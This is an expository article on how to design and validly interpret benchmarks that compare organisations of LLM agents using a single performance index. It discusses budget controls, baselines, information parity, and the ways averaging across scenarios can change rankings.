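# Comparing Organisations of AI Agents with a Single Performance Index: Design and Validity

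## What a benchmark of agent organisations compares

A benchmark of agent organisations gives the same tasks to several groups of AI agents, each working under different rules, and scores the results. In one group a coordinator may assign the work, while in another the agents may pass a draft from one to the next. All the groups usually run on the same model, so that differences in the scores reflect how the agents are organised. Some benchmarks reduce each organisation's results to a single number, a system-level performance index, and rank the organisations by it.

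OpenAI and Anthropic both now ship systems in which a lead agent creates subagents, gives each a part of the task and combines their results, according to Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). How the agents are organised can affect performance considerably. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues gave 23 hard research-level mathematics problems to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol under three arrangements. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organisation that explored alternatives and then had a team check each promising answer solved 18 (78%). These are large differences for a single model, though the sample is small.

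### Agents and the rules they work under

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop and lets it act. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent by four parts: a language model that does the reasoning, a set of tools it may call, a memory, and a decision function π that maps the history so far to the next action. At each step, the agent chooses an action a = π(h) from its history h, the environment returns an observation o, and the program appends the pair (a, o) to h. An agent fixing a bug might search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the failures and edit again. Kim and colleagues count a system as a single agent as long as one such loop does all the work, even if the model reviews its own answers.

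An organisation is the set of rules for who does what, who communicates with whom and who decides. The idea is older than language models. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, defined it as "the collection of roles, relationships, and authority structures" that governs a system's behaviour. A role might be "researcher" or "critic". A communication link determines whose output an agent can read. Decision rights include the right to assign work, reject it or declare it finished.

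Decision rights are easy to overlook because a designer can change them while leaving nearly everything else the same. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tested such a change with a team of five agents: a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager. The team wrote business reports on 43 laptops, once under each of two arrangements, with the same worker prompts, tools, data and models. In the hierarchical arrangement, the Manager could reject a worker's output and require the worker to redo it, at most twice per run. In the flat arrangement, the Manager could only comment. A panel of five language models rated the flat team's reports slightly more useful (4.72 against 4.62 on a five-point scale), and the hierarchical team used 51.5% more tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. However, the arrangements also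 differed in what the Manager read, which was the team's whole record in the hierarchical one and only the latest output in the flat one. Results can also differ on other tasks. Agachan and colleagues cite *OrgAgent* (2026), where a layered organisation beat a flat one on reading comprehension, a task with short answers that a manager can check easily.

Whether an organisation includes the models themselves depends on how it is defined. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes them, defining an organisation as roles, an assignment of models to those roles, a coordination mechanism and an allocation of responsibilities. *LAMAS*, by Dellen, Köhler-Bußmeier and colleagues, separates the position, with its permissions and obligations, from the member who fills it, who could be a person, a conventional program or a language model agent. A narrower definition,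 which covers only the positions and the rules between them, suits a benchmark better. Under that definition, putting a stronger model in the coordinator's position spoils the comparison without creating a new organisation.

### The main forms

The simplest form is a single agent that does everything, and it usually serves as the baseline. In another form, independent agents work on the task without contact, and an aggregator merges their outputs. In the version Kim and colleagues tested, the aggregator joined the outputs without comparing them. A pipeline passes the work along a fixed sequence, as in Agachan and colleagues' flat team, where it went from Researcher to Analyst to Writer to Critic.

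In a centralised organisation, one coordinator splits the task, gives the parts to workers and collects the results, and the workers do not communicate with each other. A hierarchical organisation has more layers, arranged in a tree where information travels up and instructions travel down. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Hierarchy Help?*, built a hierarchical organisation for a simulated factory, where a plant agent picks an area, the area's agent picks a work cell, and the cell has to accept the job.

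Peer-to-peer organisations have no coordinator, so any agent can message any other, and they settle on an answer over rounds of discussion. The number of possible links grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten peers have 45, whereas a coordinator with nine workers needs nine. Current agents also struggle to work this way. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

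Market forms allocate work through bidding. The classic procedure is the contract net, from 1980. An agent announces a task, other agents decide whether to bid and describe what they offer, and the announcer selects a winner. The winner may do the job or subcontract parts of it in the same way. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions individual reasoning steps among models and tools. It adjusts each bidder's confidence to match the bidder's calibrated competence, so that an overconfident model does not win work it cannot do.

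In a blackboard organisation, which also dates back to 1980, agents coordinate by reading from and writing to a shared workspace. Several recent versions for language models keep a control agent that selects who acts next, but *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) presents a version without one, in which agents claim work from a queue and post their findings for the others to build on. Holonic organisations consist of nested groups that each keep some autonomy. In Wang and colleagues' holonic factory, a cell may refuse a job. The area's agent then tries neighbouring cells, and the plant agent steps in only if those attempts fail.

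These forms overlap. For instance, both of Agachan and colleagues' teams used a blackboard, although one was flat and the other hierarchical. A label such as "hierarchical" therefore describes fairly little of what a benchmark runs and scores, which is one particular set of prompts, links and rights.

### The question before language models

Dellen and colleagues place the most intensive period of research on agent organisations between 1990 and 2010. Horling and Lesser's survey, from the middle of that period, covers nine forms of organisation and their combinations, and lists the benefits and drawbacks of each. Hierarchies cope well with scale, but the agent at the top can become a bottleneck, and its failure can disable the whole system. Markets are good at allocation, but bidders may collude, and choosing the winners can take a lot of computation. Holonic groups adapt easily, which makes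 their overall performance hard to predict. Horling and Lesser concluded that no form is best in all situations and that the choice depends on the goals, the resources and the environment.

A survey of this kind cannot establish how large the differences are. For that somebody has to build the organisations and run them. Bernstein, Geurtz and Koeman (2019), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Multi-Agent Organisational Paradigms in a Real-Time Strategy Environment*, did so at Delft University of Technology with the computer game StarCraft: Brood War. Ten identical soldiers, each under its own agent, fought ten more under the game's built-in AI. All stood on flat ground within range of each other, so the only thing left to decide was whom to shoot. Every organisation pursued the same strategy, which was to finish off the weakest enemy without wasting shots on one already doomed. They differed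 in how the agents arrived at their targets:

- Individual agents watched the battlefield and did not communicate.
- Swarm agents took turns to read a blackboard and post their intended shots.
- In the market, an auction house sold shots at particular enemies to the highest bidders.
- In the hierarchy, a control agent chose every target.

Each organisation fought 1,000 battles. The figures for survivors and health are averages over the battles it won.

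| Organisation | Battles won | Surviving soldiers | Remaining health | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 95.1% | 3.22 | 94.2 | 215 |
| Hierarchy | 93.7% | 3.00 | 85.4 | 152 |
| Individual | 92.7% | 2.71 | 73.7 | 91 |
| Swarm | 92.0% | 2.70 | 71.6 | 137 |

The market did best in battle but required the most code. With 1,000 battles each, the difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the market's lead of 3.1 points over the swarm is probably real, while its lead of 1.4 over the hierarchy could be luck. The survivor counts separate the market from the hierarchy much more clearly. The swarm shared information on the blackboard but did not measurably outperform the individual agents. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the game's delay of two frames was too short for agents that don't communicate to waste many shots, and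 they expected the swarm to do better with a longer delay. These results come from one scenario, and the researchers predicted that several simultaneous battles would require a major rewrite of the hierarchy.

Results from that era may not hold for language model agents. As Agachan and colleagues point out, the program code in older systems fixed how an agent responded to an order, whereas an instruction from a language model manager also changes the text that the worker writes. Researchers therefore have to run the experiments again with the new agents.

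### One comparison from start to finish

A benchmark of agent organisations gives every organisation the same fixed set of tasks or simulated situations, called the scenario suite. A run is one attempt by one organisation at one scenario. *MAC-Bench* (2026), for example, tests one single-agent system and four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks. Each system attempts each task once with each of two models, which makes 480 runs. A component measure is a single quantity recorded for a run, such as success, tokens used, time taken or messages sent. The index is the one number computed for each organisation from its component measures across the suite.

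In a hypothetical example, a company wants to compare a centralised team, in which a coordinator directs three workers, with a pipeline of four agents. Both use the same model and tools. The suite's two scenarios are writing a report from twenty documents and repairing a faulty program. Each organisation attempts each scenario once, with a limit of one million tokens and 60 minutes per run. The company records three measures, which are the share of quality checks that the output passes, the tokens used and the minutes taken.

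| Scenario | Organisation | Checks passed | Tokens | Minutes | Run score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Centralised | 90% | 600,000 | 15 | 0.77 |
| Report | Pipeline | 80% | 300,000 | 30 | 0.72 |
| Repair | Centralised | 60% | 800,000 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Repair | Pipeline | 70% | 400,000 | 24 | 0.66 |

Percentages, tokens and minutes have different units, so the company first converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1 on which higher is better. For the centralised team's report, the checks become 0.90. The team used 60% of its tokens and a quarter of its time, so those measures become the shares left over, 0.40 and 0.75. The company then gives quality a weight of 0.6 and the other two measures 0.2 each:

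0.6 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.77

The same calculation gives the other values in the last column. Averaged over the two scenarios, the index is 0.635 for the centralised team and 0.69 for the pipeline, so the pipeline ranks first, although the centralised team scored higher on the report.

The company had to choose nearly everything in that calculation. It gave both organisations the same model, tools and total allowance, so that neither could win through a better model, better tools or more computation. It picked two scenarios and counted them equally. It left out the number of messages, and it had to decide who writes the quality checks and whether a program, a person or another language model applies them. It also chose the conversion to a common scale, the weights and the use of an average, and it decided to stop after one run each.

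The weights in a single index determine how much extra cost and time a higher score justifies. Vals AI measured score, cost and time for agents building 50 web applications. With Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, a team passed 93.2% of the tests and a single agent passed 89.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The team cost $122 per application and took a median of 174 minutes, compared with $23.77 and 75 minutes for the single agent. Vals AI reported the three measures separately. Combining them into one number would require deciding how many points of score are worth an extra $98 and 99 minutes. If developers then tune their organisations to that number, it will tend to stop tracking the goal it was meant to measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

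How much the company can rely on the difference between 0.69 and 0.635 depends partly on repeatability, the degree to which running the same comparison again gives the same scores and ranking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that groups of agents can behave differently from one run to the next, even from an identical starting state. If the centralised team tried the repair again and passed 80% of the checks instead of 60%, with everything else unchanged, its index would rise to 0.695 and it would take first place.

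It also depends on validity, which is how well the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a score. If further runs agree, the company can conclude that the pipeline does better on these two scenarios under these weights. To justify using pipelines for its daily work, the company also needs scenarios that resemble that work and checks that capture what its customers care about. Repeatability does not guarantee either. If a suite contained only program repairs, the pipeline could come first in a hundred runs and the company would still not know which organisation writes better reports.

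## Holding everything constant except the organisation

Two organisations can score differently for reasons other than how they are organised. One may have had a better model, clearer prompts, more useful tools, more computation or information that the other lacked. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations often changed prompts, tools and budgets along with the organisation, so nobody could tell which change mattered. A benchmark can hold each of these constant, but every control has a drawback, and some controls change the organisations under test.

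### Models, prompts and tools

Experimenters usually control for the model by running every agent on the same one, but the ranking may then hold only for that model. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models with equal scores on a general capability index on the same web-browsing tasks. The best team beat the single agent by 6.7% with GPT-5.2 and by 41.2% with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Repeating a benchmark with several models shows how far its ranking carries over, but multiplies the cost. As a compromise, in their experiment on report-writing teams, Agachan and colleagues drew the model for each role at random from a pool of five and gave both teams the same draw for each product.

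Using the same model does not guarantee the same behaviour. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where identical model weights gave different outputs because different software ran them. In a long task, one small difference can change the next tool call and everything after it. A provider's content filter may also block a request before the model answers, and a benchmark that records only final answers will count that as a failure. Experimenters can control for these effects by fixing the provider, version and software, and by logging blocked requests separately.

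Prompts cannot be identical across organisations, because a coordinator needs instructions that a lone agent does not. Kim and colleagues therefore used one template per benchmark and added a short extension for each role. However, a shared template may suit one organisation better than another. Kim and colleagues did not tune their prompts, and they acknowledge that tuning them for each organisation might change the results.

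To control for tools, evaluators give every organisation the same set in the same format. The program around the model also affects the comparison because, as Zhu and colleagues note, it determines whether a badly formed tool call is repaired, retried or rejected. A team will look more capable if its program repairs or retries more of these calls. Live web search adds another difference, since results change from day to day. A fixed collection of documents removes this difference but makes the task less realistic. Identical tools also put organisations built on specialisation at a disadvantage, because their design gives each agent only the few tools its job requires.

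### The design of Kim and colleagues

Kim and colleagues applied controls of this kind to 260 configurations, each consisting of one model working under one organisation on one benchmark. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which differ in two respects:

| | Workers do not communicate | Workers communicate |
|---|---|---|
| **No coordinator** | Independent | Decentralised |
| **Coordinator** | Centralised | Hybrid |

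This layout lets researchers measure the effect of a coordinator separately from the effect of communication between workers. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked under all five organisations on four benchmarks, giving 180 configurations. The other 80 came from two further benchmarks with only eight models, because Anthropic had withdrawn one. Each configuration attempted 50 to 100 tasks on the first four benchmarks and 20 on the other two. Depending on the benchmark, the average effect of using a team ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%.

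Kim and colleagues say they matched computation by giving each organisation the same maximum number of total iterations, where an iteration is one pass through an agent's loop of reasoning and acting. Under this rule, each agent in a team can take fewer steps than an agent working alone. With 12 iterations, a single agent can take 12 steps in a row, while three agents get four each. If a task needs seven steps that each depend on the one before, no member of the team can finish it alone. Kim and colleagues explain some of their results this way, saying that dividing the budget leaves each agent too little for tasks that involve many tools. If so, part of the penalty for teams comes from the budget rule, and a user who sets no such limit might not see it.

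However, the published figures do not fit equal budgets. The table sets the iteration limits in the paper's appendix beside what the agents used.

| Organisation | Iteration limit | Average turns | Overhead | Tokens per task (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10 | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | – | 11.4 | 58% | 1.3 |
| Decentralised | 3 agents × 3 rounds × 3 = 27 | 26.1 | 263% | 2.9 |
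| Centralised | 3 agents × 5 rounds × 3 = 45 | 27.7 | 285% | 3.1 |
| Hybrid | – | 44.3 | 515% | 4.8 |

The overhead is the percentage increase in turns, which for the centralised team is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%. The last column is the published success rate divided by the published number of successes per 1,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues also state that they matched all systems for reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. That could be consistent with the published figures if the budget left out messages between agents, but the iteration limits were also unequal. A centralised worker could take up to 15 iterations, more than the single agent's 10, although it had to report back after every three. The higher limit weakens the explanation that team members ran short.

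If the teams did use more computation than the single agent, the extra computation may account for some of the gain where a team won. It also strengthens the case against any team that lost, because a shortage of total computation cannot explain the loss.

### Tokens, money, calls and time

The unit used to match budgets can determine which organisation wins. In the earlier example of the company's report, the centralised team used 600,000 tokens and 15 minutes, and the pipeline used 300,000 tokens and 30 minutes. A limit of 300,000 tokens would stop the centralised team halfway through its work, while a limit of 15 minutes would stop the pipeline halfway.

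Matching by tokens shows which organisation makes the best use of a given amount of model input and output. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) matched the tokens that models spent on reasoning, using questions that require combining several facts. Single agents did as well as teams or better. The control was hard to apply, because Tran and Kiela found faults in how providers' interfaces enforce a reasoning budget, particularly for Gemini 2.5, that can make teams look better than they are. A token limit also means that a team's messages use up tokens it could have spent on the task. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026), a study of automated research systems, suggests this as one reason why extra communication and checking did not always help. Testing at several budget sizes would show whether a team had a poor method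 or too few tokens to carry it out.

Matching organisations by money shows a buyer which one gives the best result for a given sum. Matching by tokens is a poor substitute because token prices differ. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes 16 agents that each had an allowance of 32 million tokens and $280. In the trial phase, 59% of the cost came from cache reads, which are charges for reusing text the provider has already processed. In the main experiment, the money limit constrained 12 of the 16 agents. However, prices change, so a ranking by money can go out of date even if the agents stay the same.

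A limit on calls, meaning separate requests to a model, suits a user whose provider restricts how many requests they can make. However, it does not account for length, and one call may be a hundred times longer than another. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of agents that write code with a proof of correctness, used calls to compare giving more resources to one system with running two separate copies of it. One larger system was better up to about 1,200 calls for a team that split the problem into subgoals, but only up to about 22 for agents working in sequence. A comparison at 100 calls would therefore favour one larger system for the team and two copies for the sequential agents, while a comparison at 2,000 would favour two copies for both.

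Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline, and it favours organisations that work in parallel. It can rank organisations differently from token counts. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs, but the multi-agent runs took the longest. The two groups worked on different scenarios, so the figures do not show which organisation is more efficient, only that a token count can miss the time agents spend coordinating. Elapsed time also varies with the provider's hardware and how busy it is.

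There is also a case for not matching total computation. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that the amount of computation is a property of the organisation. A pipeline that passes its context through three stages uses more computation than three agents that each answer once, and equalising them would mean cutting the pipeline short or padding the independent agents' work. They capped each call at 1,500 output tokens, let the totals vary and reported them as results. Five organisations forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets. The pipeline had the lowest error, 0.153 against 0.159 for independent agents, but cost $0.36 per market against $0.10. None of the differences in error was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

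Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that no organisation reached their safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question, but the lowest average they report is 15,113. A benchmark should publish the limit and the actual use for every run, in more than one unit, so that readers can spot such contradictions.

### The case for a single-agent baseline

Ranking teams against each other cannot show whether using a team was worthwhile compared with using a single agent. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared their five organisations with the market price, which none of them beat, but not with a single agent. Their results therefore leave open whether one agent using the same model would have forecast just as well at lower cost.

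A single-agent baseline is one agent with the same model and tools doing the same tasks alone. Comparisons depend heavily on how much work this agent is allowed to do. *PACE* (2026) pools published comparisons between teams and single models and sorts them by the kind of baseline. The scores below are differences on a 0-to-1 scale, and a negative number means the teams did worse.

| Baseline | Comparisons | Average difference | Share in which the team was ahead |
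|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 358 | −0.032 | 37% |
| Several answers sampled from one model | 360 | −0.051 | 24% |
| Matched reasoning tokens or iterations | 114 | −0.012 | – |

Sampling several answers is an important baseline because it needs few resources compared with a team. The model answers the same question repeatedly, and usually the most frequent answer is chosen. If a debate between three agents does no better than a vote over three separate answers, the debate has added nothing. The averages need careful interpretation because one study supplied 180 of the comparisons in the first row. Weighting every study equally shrinks that difference to −0.010. The averages also combine many tasks and kinds of team, and some teams did score higher. On one set of exam questions, debate beat voting by 0.013 with roughly comparable computation.

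The baseline can also expose a specific weakness. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that used search tools directly with one that delegated the work to other agents. Delegation did not consistently improve accuracy. On questions about events after the coordinating model's training, delegation could lower accuracy substantially, while the same model did much better when it used the tools directly. Coordinators distorted the queries they passed on, and information was lost when results were passed back.

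This does not prove that one agent is always enough. Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. They expect teams to become competitive when the agent falls short of this, for example by overlooking relevant material. A single-agent baseline that beats teams on short questions may therefore lose to them on a task that fills its context with hundreds of pages.

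### Information that only one team receives

Extra information is easier to miss than extra computation. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) argue that if a team has more tools, more retrieved documents or a longer shared record than its rival, its higher score may reflect only the extra information. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov credit this objection at one point to "As et al.", a misspelling of Ao.

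The argument starts from a simple model. Let Y be the correct answer, S all the information that reaches the team from outside, and A the team's final answer. S includes the user's request, search results and the output of any test the agents run. A loss function ℓ(A, Y) measures how bad the answer is. Ao and colleagues prove that

expected ℓ(A, Y) ≥ V(S),

where V(S) is the smallest expected loss that any decision rule could achieve with S. The agents write their messages on the basis of S, perhaps with some randomness, so the messages cannot contain anything about Y that was not already in S. Summaries can lose information, but discussion cannot create it. An ideal decision-maker who saw all of S would thus do at least as well as any team.

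Real models are not ideal decision-makers, so a team may still beat a single agent that has the same information by using it better. But if S differs between two organisations in a benchmark, we cannot tell from their scores whether the organisation or the information made the difference.

In one of Ao and colleagues' experiments, a single agent answered four-way multiple-choice questions about 200 fictional entities. It scored 24.3% without a lookup tool, about what guessing would give, and 82.7% with one. If a benchmark had given the tool only to a team, this 58-point gain would have been wrongly attributed to the team's organisation, even though the organisation was the same in both conditions of the experiment.

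A second experiment tested how much information is lost inside a team. GPT-4.1 mini answered 200 ordinary exam questions, first alone and then as a chain in which each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. Accuracy fell from 90.7% alone to 43.5% with three agents and 22.5% with five. This is a harsh test of a pipeline, since the first agent was the only one to see the question and had instructions not to answer it. In a test on 50 questions, three agents scored 75.2% when they passed on probabilities for the four options and 58.1% when they passed on prose. So the format of the messages can matter a lot, even when pipelines are the same length.

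Ao and colleagues propose that every organisation should receive the same outside information, and that the agent making the final decision in each should be able to receive the same amount of information from the other agents. The first control is reasonable, but the second can remove part of what a benchmark is meant to compare, because who reads what is one of the rules that define an organisation. For example, a shared workspace would lose its main advantage if it were limited to the length of a pipeline's handover note.

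Parallel search falls between the two. Three agents with the same search tool as a single agent may find more documents because they look in more places. Under Ao and colleagues' definition, this is a change in information, but the organisation caused it, and a user would still benefit. A benchmark can separate the effects of searching and reasoning by giving the single agent the documents the team found. If the performance gap closes, the team's advantage came from searching, not from how it reasoned about the results.

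### Changing a single decision right

The experiment by Agachan and colleagues comes closer than most to changing one rule at a time. The flat and hierarchical teams had the same roles and communication links, and the intended difference was loop-back authority, the Manager's right to send work back and require a revision. Both teams reported on the same 43 laptops, so the researchers could compare the reports in pairs.

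The flat team's small lead in usefulness was statistically significant (p = 0.009) and equalled 0.42 standard deviations of the differences between paired reports. The flat team also scored higher on clarity, at about 4.45 against 4.36 (p = 0.030), but this difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded any one of three particular judge models from the panel of five. Both teams reported the laptops' specifications almost perfectly. The hierarchical team used more tokens, so extra computation cannot explain the flat team's lead.

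The drafts suggest that the gap arose during revision. The hierarchical Writer's first drafts did not differ measurably from the flat team's reports in length, vocabulary or use of hedging words such as "may" and "could". After revision, the hierarchical reports contained 53% more hedging than the flat ones. The Writer typically kept most of the draft and softened its claims. In the 11 runs where the Manager sent nothing back, the hierarchical reports scored slightly higher than the flat ones, though not significantly. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the Manager chose which drafts to send back and may have left the best ones alone.

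The two forms differ in more than the one authority link that Agachan and colleagues say separates them. What the Manager read also changed, and the hierarchical Manager worked from a list of questions about each stage and could decide when to end the run. Hierarchical runs could last 15 steps, against nine for the flat team. The experiment therefore tests the combined effect of these differences. A third team, whose Manager read everything but could only comment, would show how much of the effect comes from the right to reject.

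The evidence on quality is also limited. Two people compared the reports for 20 of the laptops and preferred the flat team's in 21 of the 39 choices that were not ties. The study covers one type of product, one Manager prompt and one run per team for each laptop. Agachan and colleagues conclude that a Manager should have this authority when it can verify the work. This is plausible, but they did not run a task in which the Manager had errors to catch.

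### Which comparison the controls serve

How much to hold constant depends on what the benchmark is meant to compare. Zhu and colleagues argue that "LLM agent performance" covers several different things. Suppose one entry scores 62 and another 58. If both used the same prompts, tools and surrounding program and differed only in the model, the scores compare models under those conditions. If each developer built a separate agent around a chosen model, the scores compare complete systems, and the higher score may come from better prompts or memory. A robustness test changes the conditions for one model or system, such as its budget or search engine, to see whether the result holds. Zhu and colleagues liken comparing models to testing engines on a bench, and comparing complete systems to timing racing cars over a lap. A faster lap does not prove that the car has the better engine, so they oppose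 putting the two kinds of result in one ranking.

The same reasoning applies to organisations. A benchmark that tests whether a hierarchy beats a pipeline should fix the model and the outside information and vary the rules. A company choosing a product should instead let each supplier bring its own prompts, tools and models, and limit only the budget and the tasks. The company's comparison can justify buying a product that happens to be hierarchical, but it provides little evidence that hierarchies are better in general.

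A serious objection to the first kind of comparison is that tight controls can test organisations in a form nobody would use. A debate may need prompts that tell agents to look for faults in each other's answers. A coordinator may need detailed instructions on how to describe a task to a worker. If the shared prompt was originally written for one agent, the single agent has an advantage that no budget rule will remove. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* reports that the same coordination methods had different effects when added to different research systems, and one suggested reason is that some systems' original prompts suited the methods better than others did.

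This objection is stronger against identical prompts and tools than against a common model or equal outside information. One answer is to equalise tuning effort instead of the prompts themselves. Each organisation would get the same number of trial runs, on tasks outside the scenario suite, for its designer to adjust the prompts and divide up the tools. This requires more work, and the designer's skill becomes another possible cause of a difference. Running the benchmark with both shared and tuned prompts helps to separate the causes. If the pipeline scores highest with both, the choice of prompts probably did not produce its lead. If the order reverses, the benchmark cannot rank the organisations independently of their prompts.

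## Choosing scenarios and averaging across them

Even when every organisation uses the same model, tools and budget, the ranking depends on the tasks in the suite. An organisation can come first on financial research and near the bottom on planning, so its average depends on how much of each the suite contains.

### How one set of tasks can decide the winner

Kim and colleagues ran their organisations on six existing benchmarks. In Finance Agent, agents answer research questions meant for an entry-level analyst, and in Workbench they do office tasks such as managing calendars and email. In PlanCraft, they craft items in the game Minecraft. In BrowseComp-Plus, they combine facts from several websites. In SWE-bench Verified, they fix real bugs in public software projects, and in Terminal-Bench they carry out tasks on the command line. The table shows the success rates of the single agent and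 two of the four kinds of team, averaged across models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Tools | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 | 5 | 0.349 | 0.631 | 0.609 |
| Workbench | 100 | 16 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.664 |
| PlanCraft | 100 | 4 | 0.568 | 0.282 | 0.332 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 3 | 0.318 | 0.319 | 0.347 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 7 | 0.522 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
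| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 2 | 0.344 | 0.278 | 0.322 |

The last two rows come from only 20 tasks each and a slightly different set of models, so the first four are safer to average. The next table shows the average of those four, then the average with each one left out in turn.

| Benchmarks averaged | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.466 | 0.463 | **0.488** |
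| Without PlanCraft | 0.432 | 0.524 | **0.540** |
| Without Finance Agent | **0.505** | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Without Workbench | 0.412 | 0.411 | **0.429** |
| Without BrowseComp-Plus | 0.515 | 0.511 | **0.535** |

With all four benchmarks, the decentralised team leads and the other two are practically level. Without PlanCraft, both teams beat the single agent by about ten percentage points. Without Finance Agent, both lose to it. Someone who read only the averages would choose a team in one case and a single agent in the other, although the agents' results on each benchmark are the same. (Kim and colleagues' own summary gives 0.477 for the decentralised team, which does not match their benchmark results but leaves the order unchanged.)

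Kim and colleagues also report that the ranking of organisations was stable across domains, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89. τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Their results for Finance Agent and PlanCraft do not fit that figure. Five organisations form ten pairs, and only three are in the same order on both benchmarks, so τ = (3 − 7)/10 = −0.4.

The winner also depends on a single set of questions in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The study moved from central to local control in 15 steps, using the same model and five agents throughout. At the central end (d = 0), a controller plans the work, picks the workers and reviews their results. At the local end (d = 1), whichever agent holds a request decides whether to carry it out, split it or forward it. In between, a coordinator breaks the request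 into units and sends each one at random to the central or the local system, with odds that depend on d. The table shows accuracy at both ends and at one setting in between.

| Question set | Central (d = 0) | d = 0.85 | Local (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.217 | 0.867 | 0.953 |
| AIME | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.662 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| RBench-T | 0.558 | 0.698 | 0.554 |
| SMFR | 0.243 | 0.382 | 0.042 |
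| Average | 0.460 | 0.681 | 0.574 |
| Average without BBH | 0.521 | 0.635 | 0.480 |

Local control has a higher average score than central control only because of BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles. BBH is also the only set for which the agents had relevant practice, because Peng and colleagues loaded them with experience from other BBH questions before these tests. The setting of 0.85 has the highest average of the 15 settings but is not the best for any of the five question sets.

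The sweep changes how requests are processed as well as who is in control. The coordinator breaks up the request and reassembles the answers at every setting except the two ends. This must account for nearly all of the rise in BBH accuracy from 0.217 to 0.750 at d = 0.0001, since practically every unit still goes to the central system at that setting.

### Averaging scores and averaging changes

Researchers often report how much a team improves on the single agent in relative terms, and then average those improvements. For the centralised team in Kim and colleagues' study, the changes on the first four benchmarks were +80.8%, −1.2%, −50.3% and +0.2%. Their mean is

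(80.8 − 1.2 − 50.3 + 0.2) / 4 = +7.4%.

The same team's average success rate was lower than the single agent's, at 0.463 against 0.466. The two results differ because relative changes give extra weight to benchmarks where the single agent scores low. The team gained 28 points on Finance Agent, where the single agent scored 0.349, and lost 29 on PlanCraft, where the single agent scored 0.568, so the relative gain was larger than the relative loss.

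Averaging relative changes can make each of two organisations look better than the other. If the centralised team is the reference instead, the single agent's changes are −44.7%, +1.3%, +101.4% and −0.2%, which average about +14%. By these averages, the team is 7% better than the single agent, and the single agent is 14% better than the team. This happens because a gain can exceed 100% while a loss cannot. If a score doubles on one benchmark and halves on another, the mean change is +25% whichever organisation is the reference.

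The geometric mean avoids this problem. It multiplies the ratios of the scores and takes the root:

(1.808 × 0.988 × 0.497 × 1.002)^(1/4) = 0.971.

By this measure the centralised team does about 3% worse than the single agent, and the result is consistent when the reference is swapped, with the single agent doing about 3% better. The decentralised team outperforms the single agent by 12% with the mean of relative changes and by 4% with the geometric mean. But a single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a rise from 1% to 2% affects it as much as a rise from 40% to 80%.

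For success rates, the ordinary average is usually the easiest to justify because it is the share of tasks an organisation would complete if its work came in equal parts from each benchmark. Even with equal weights, benchmarks with wider gaps between organisations have more influence on the ranking. The three organisations are within three points of each other on BrowseComp-Plus and more than 28 points apart on Finance Agent and PlanCraft, so those two benchmarks largely determine the order.

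### Which tasks suit a team

The contrast between Finance Agent and PlanCraft probably has to do with how easily the work divides. In the financial research that Kim and colleagues describe, one agent covered regulation and news, another read company filings and a third looked at operations. None had to wait for the others, and a coordinator combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the item. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary and every agent could already see the inventory.

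This explanation is plausible, but Kim and colleagues picked their examples after seeing the results. They also gave each benchmark a complexity score, but the scores for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) are too close to distinguish the two cases. The score is also partly based on how much teams lost on the benchmark, whereas a property meant to predict where teams do well has to be measured without using their results.

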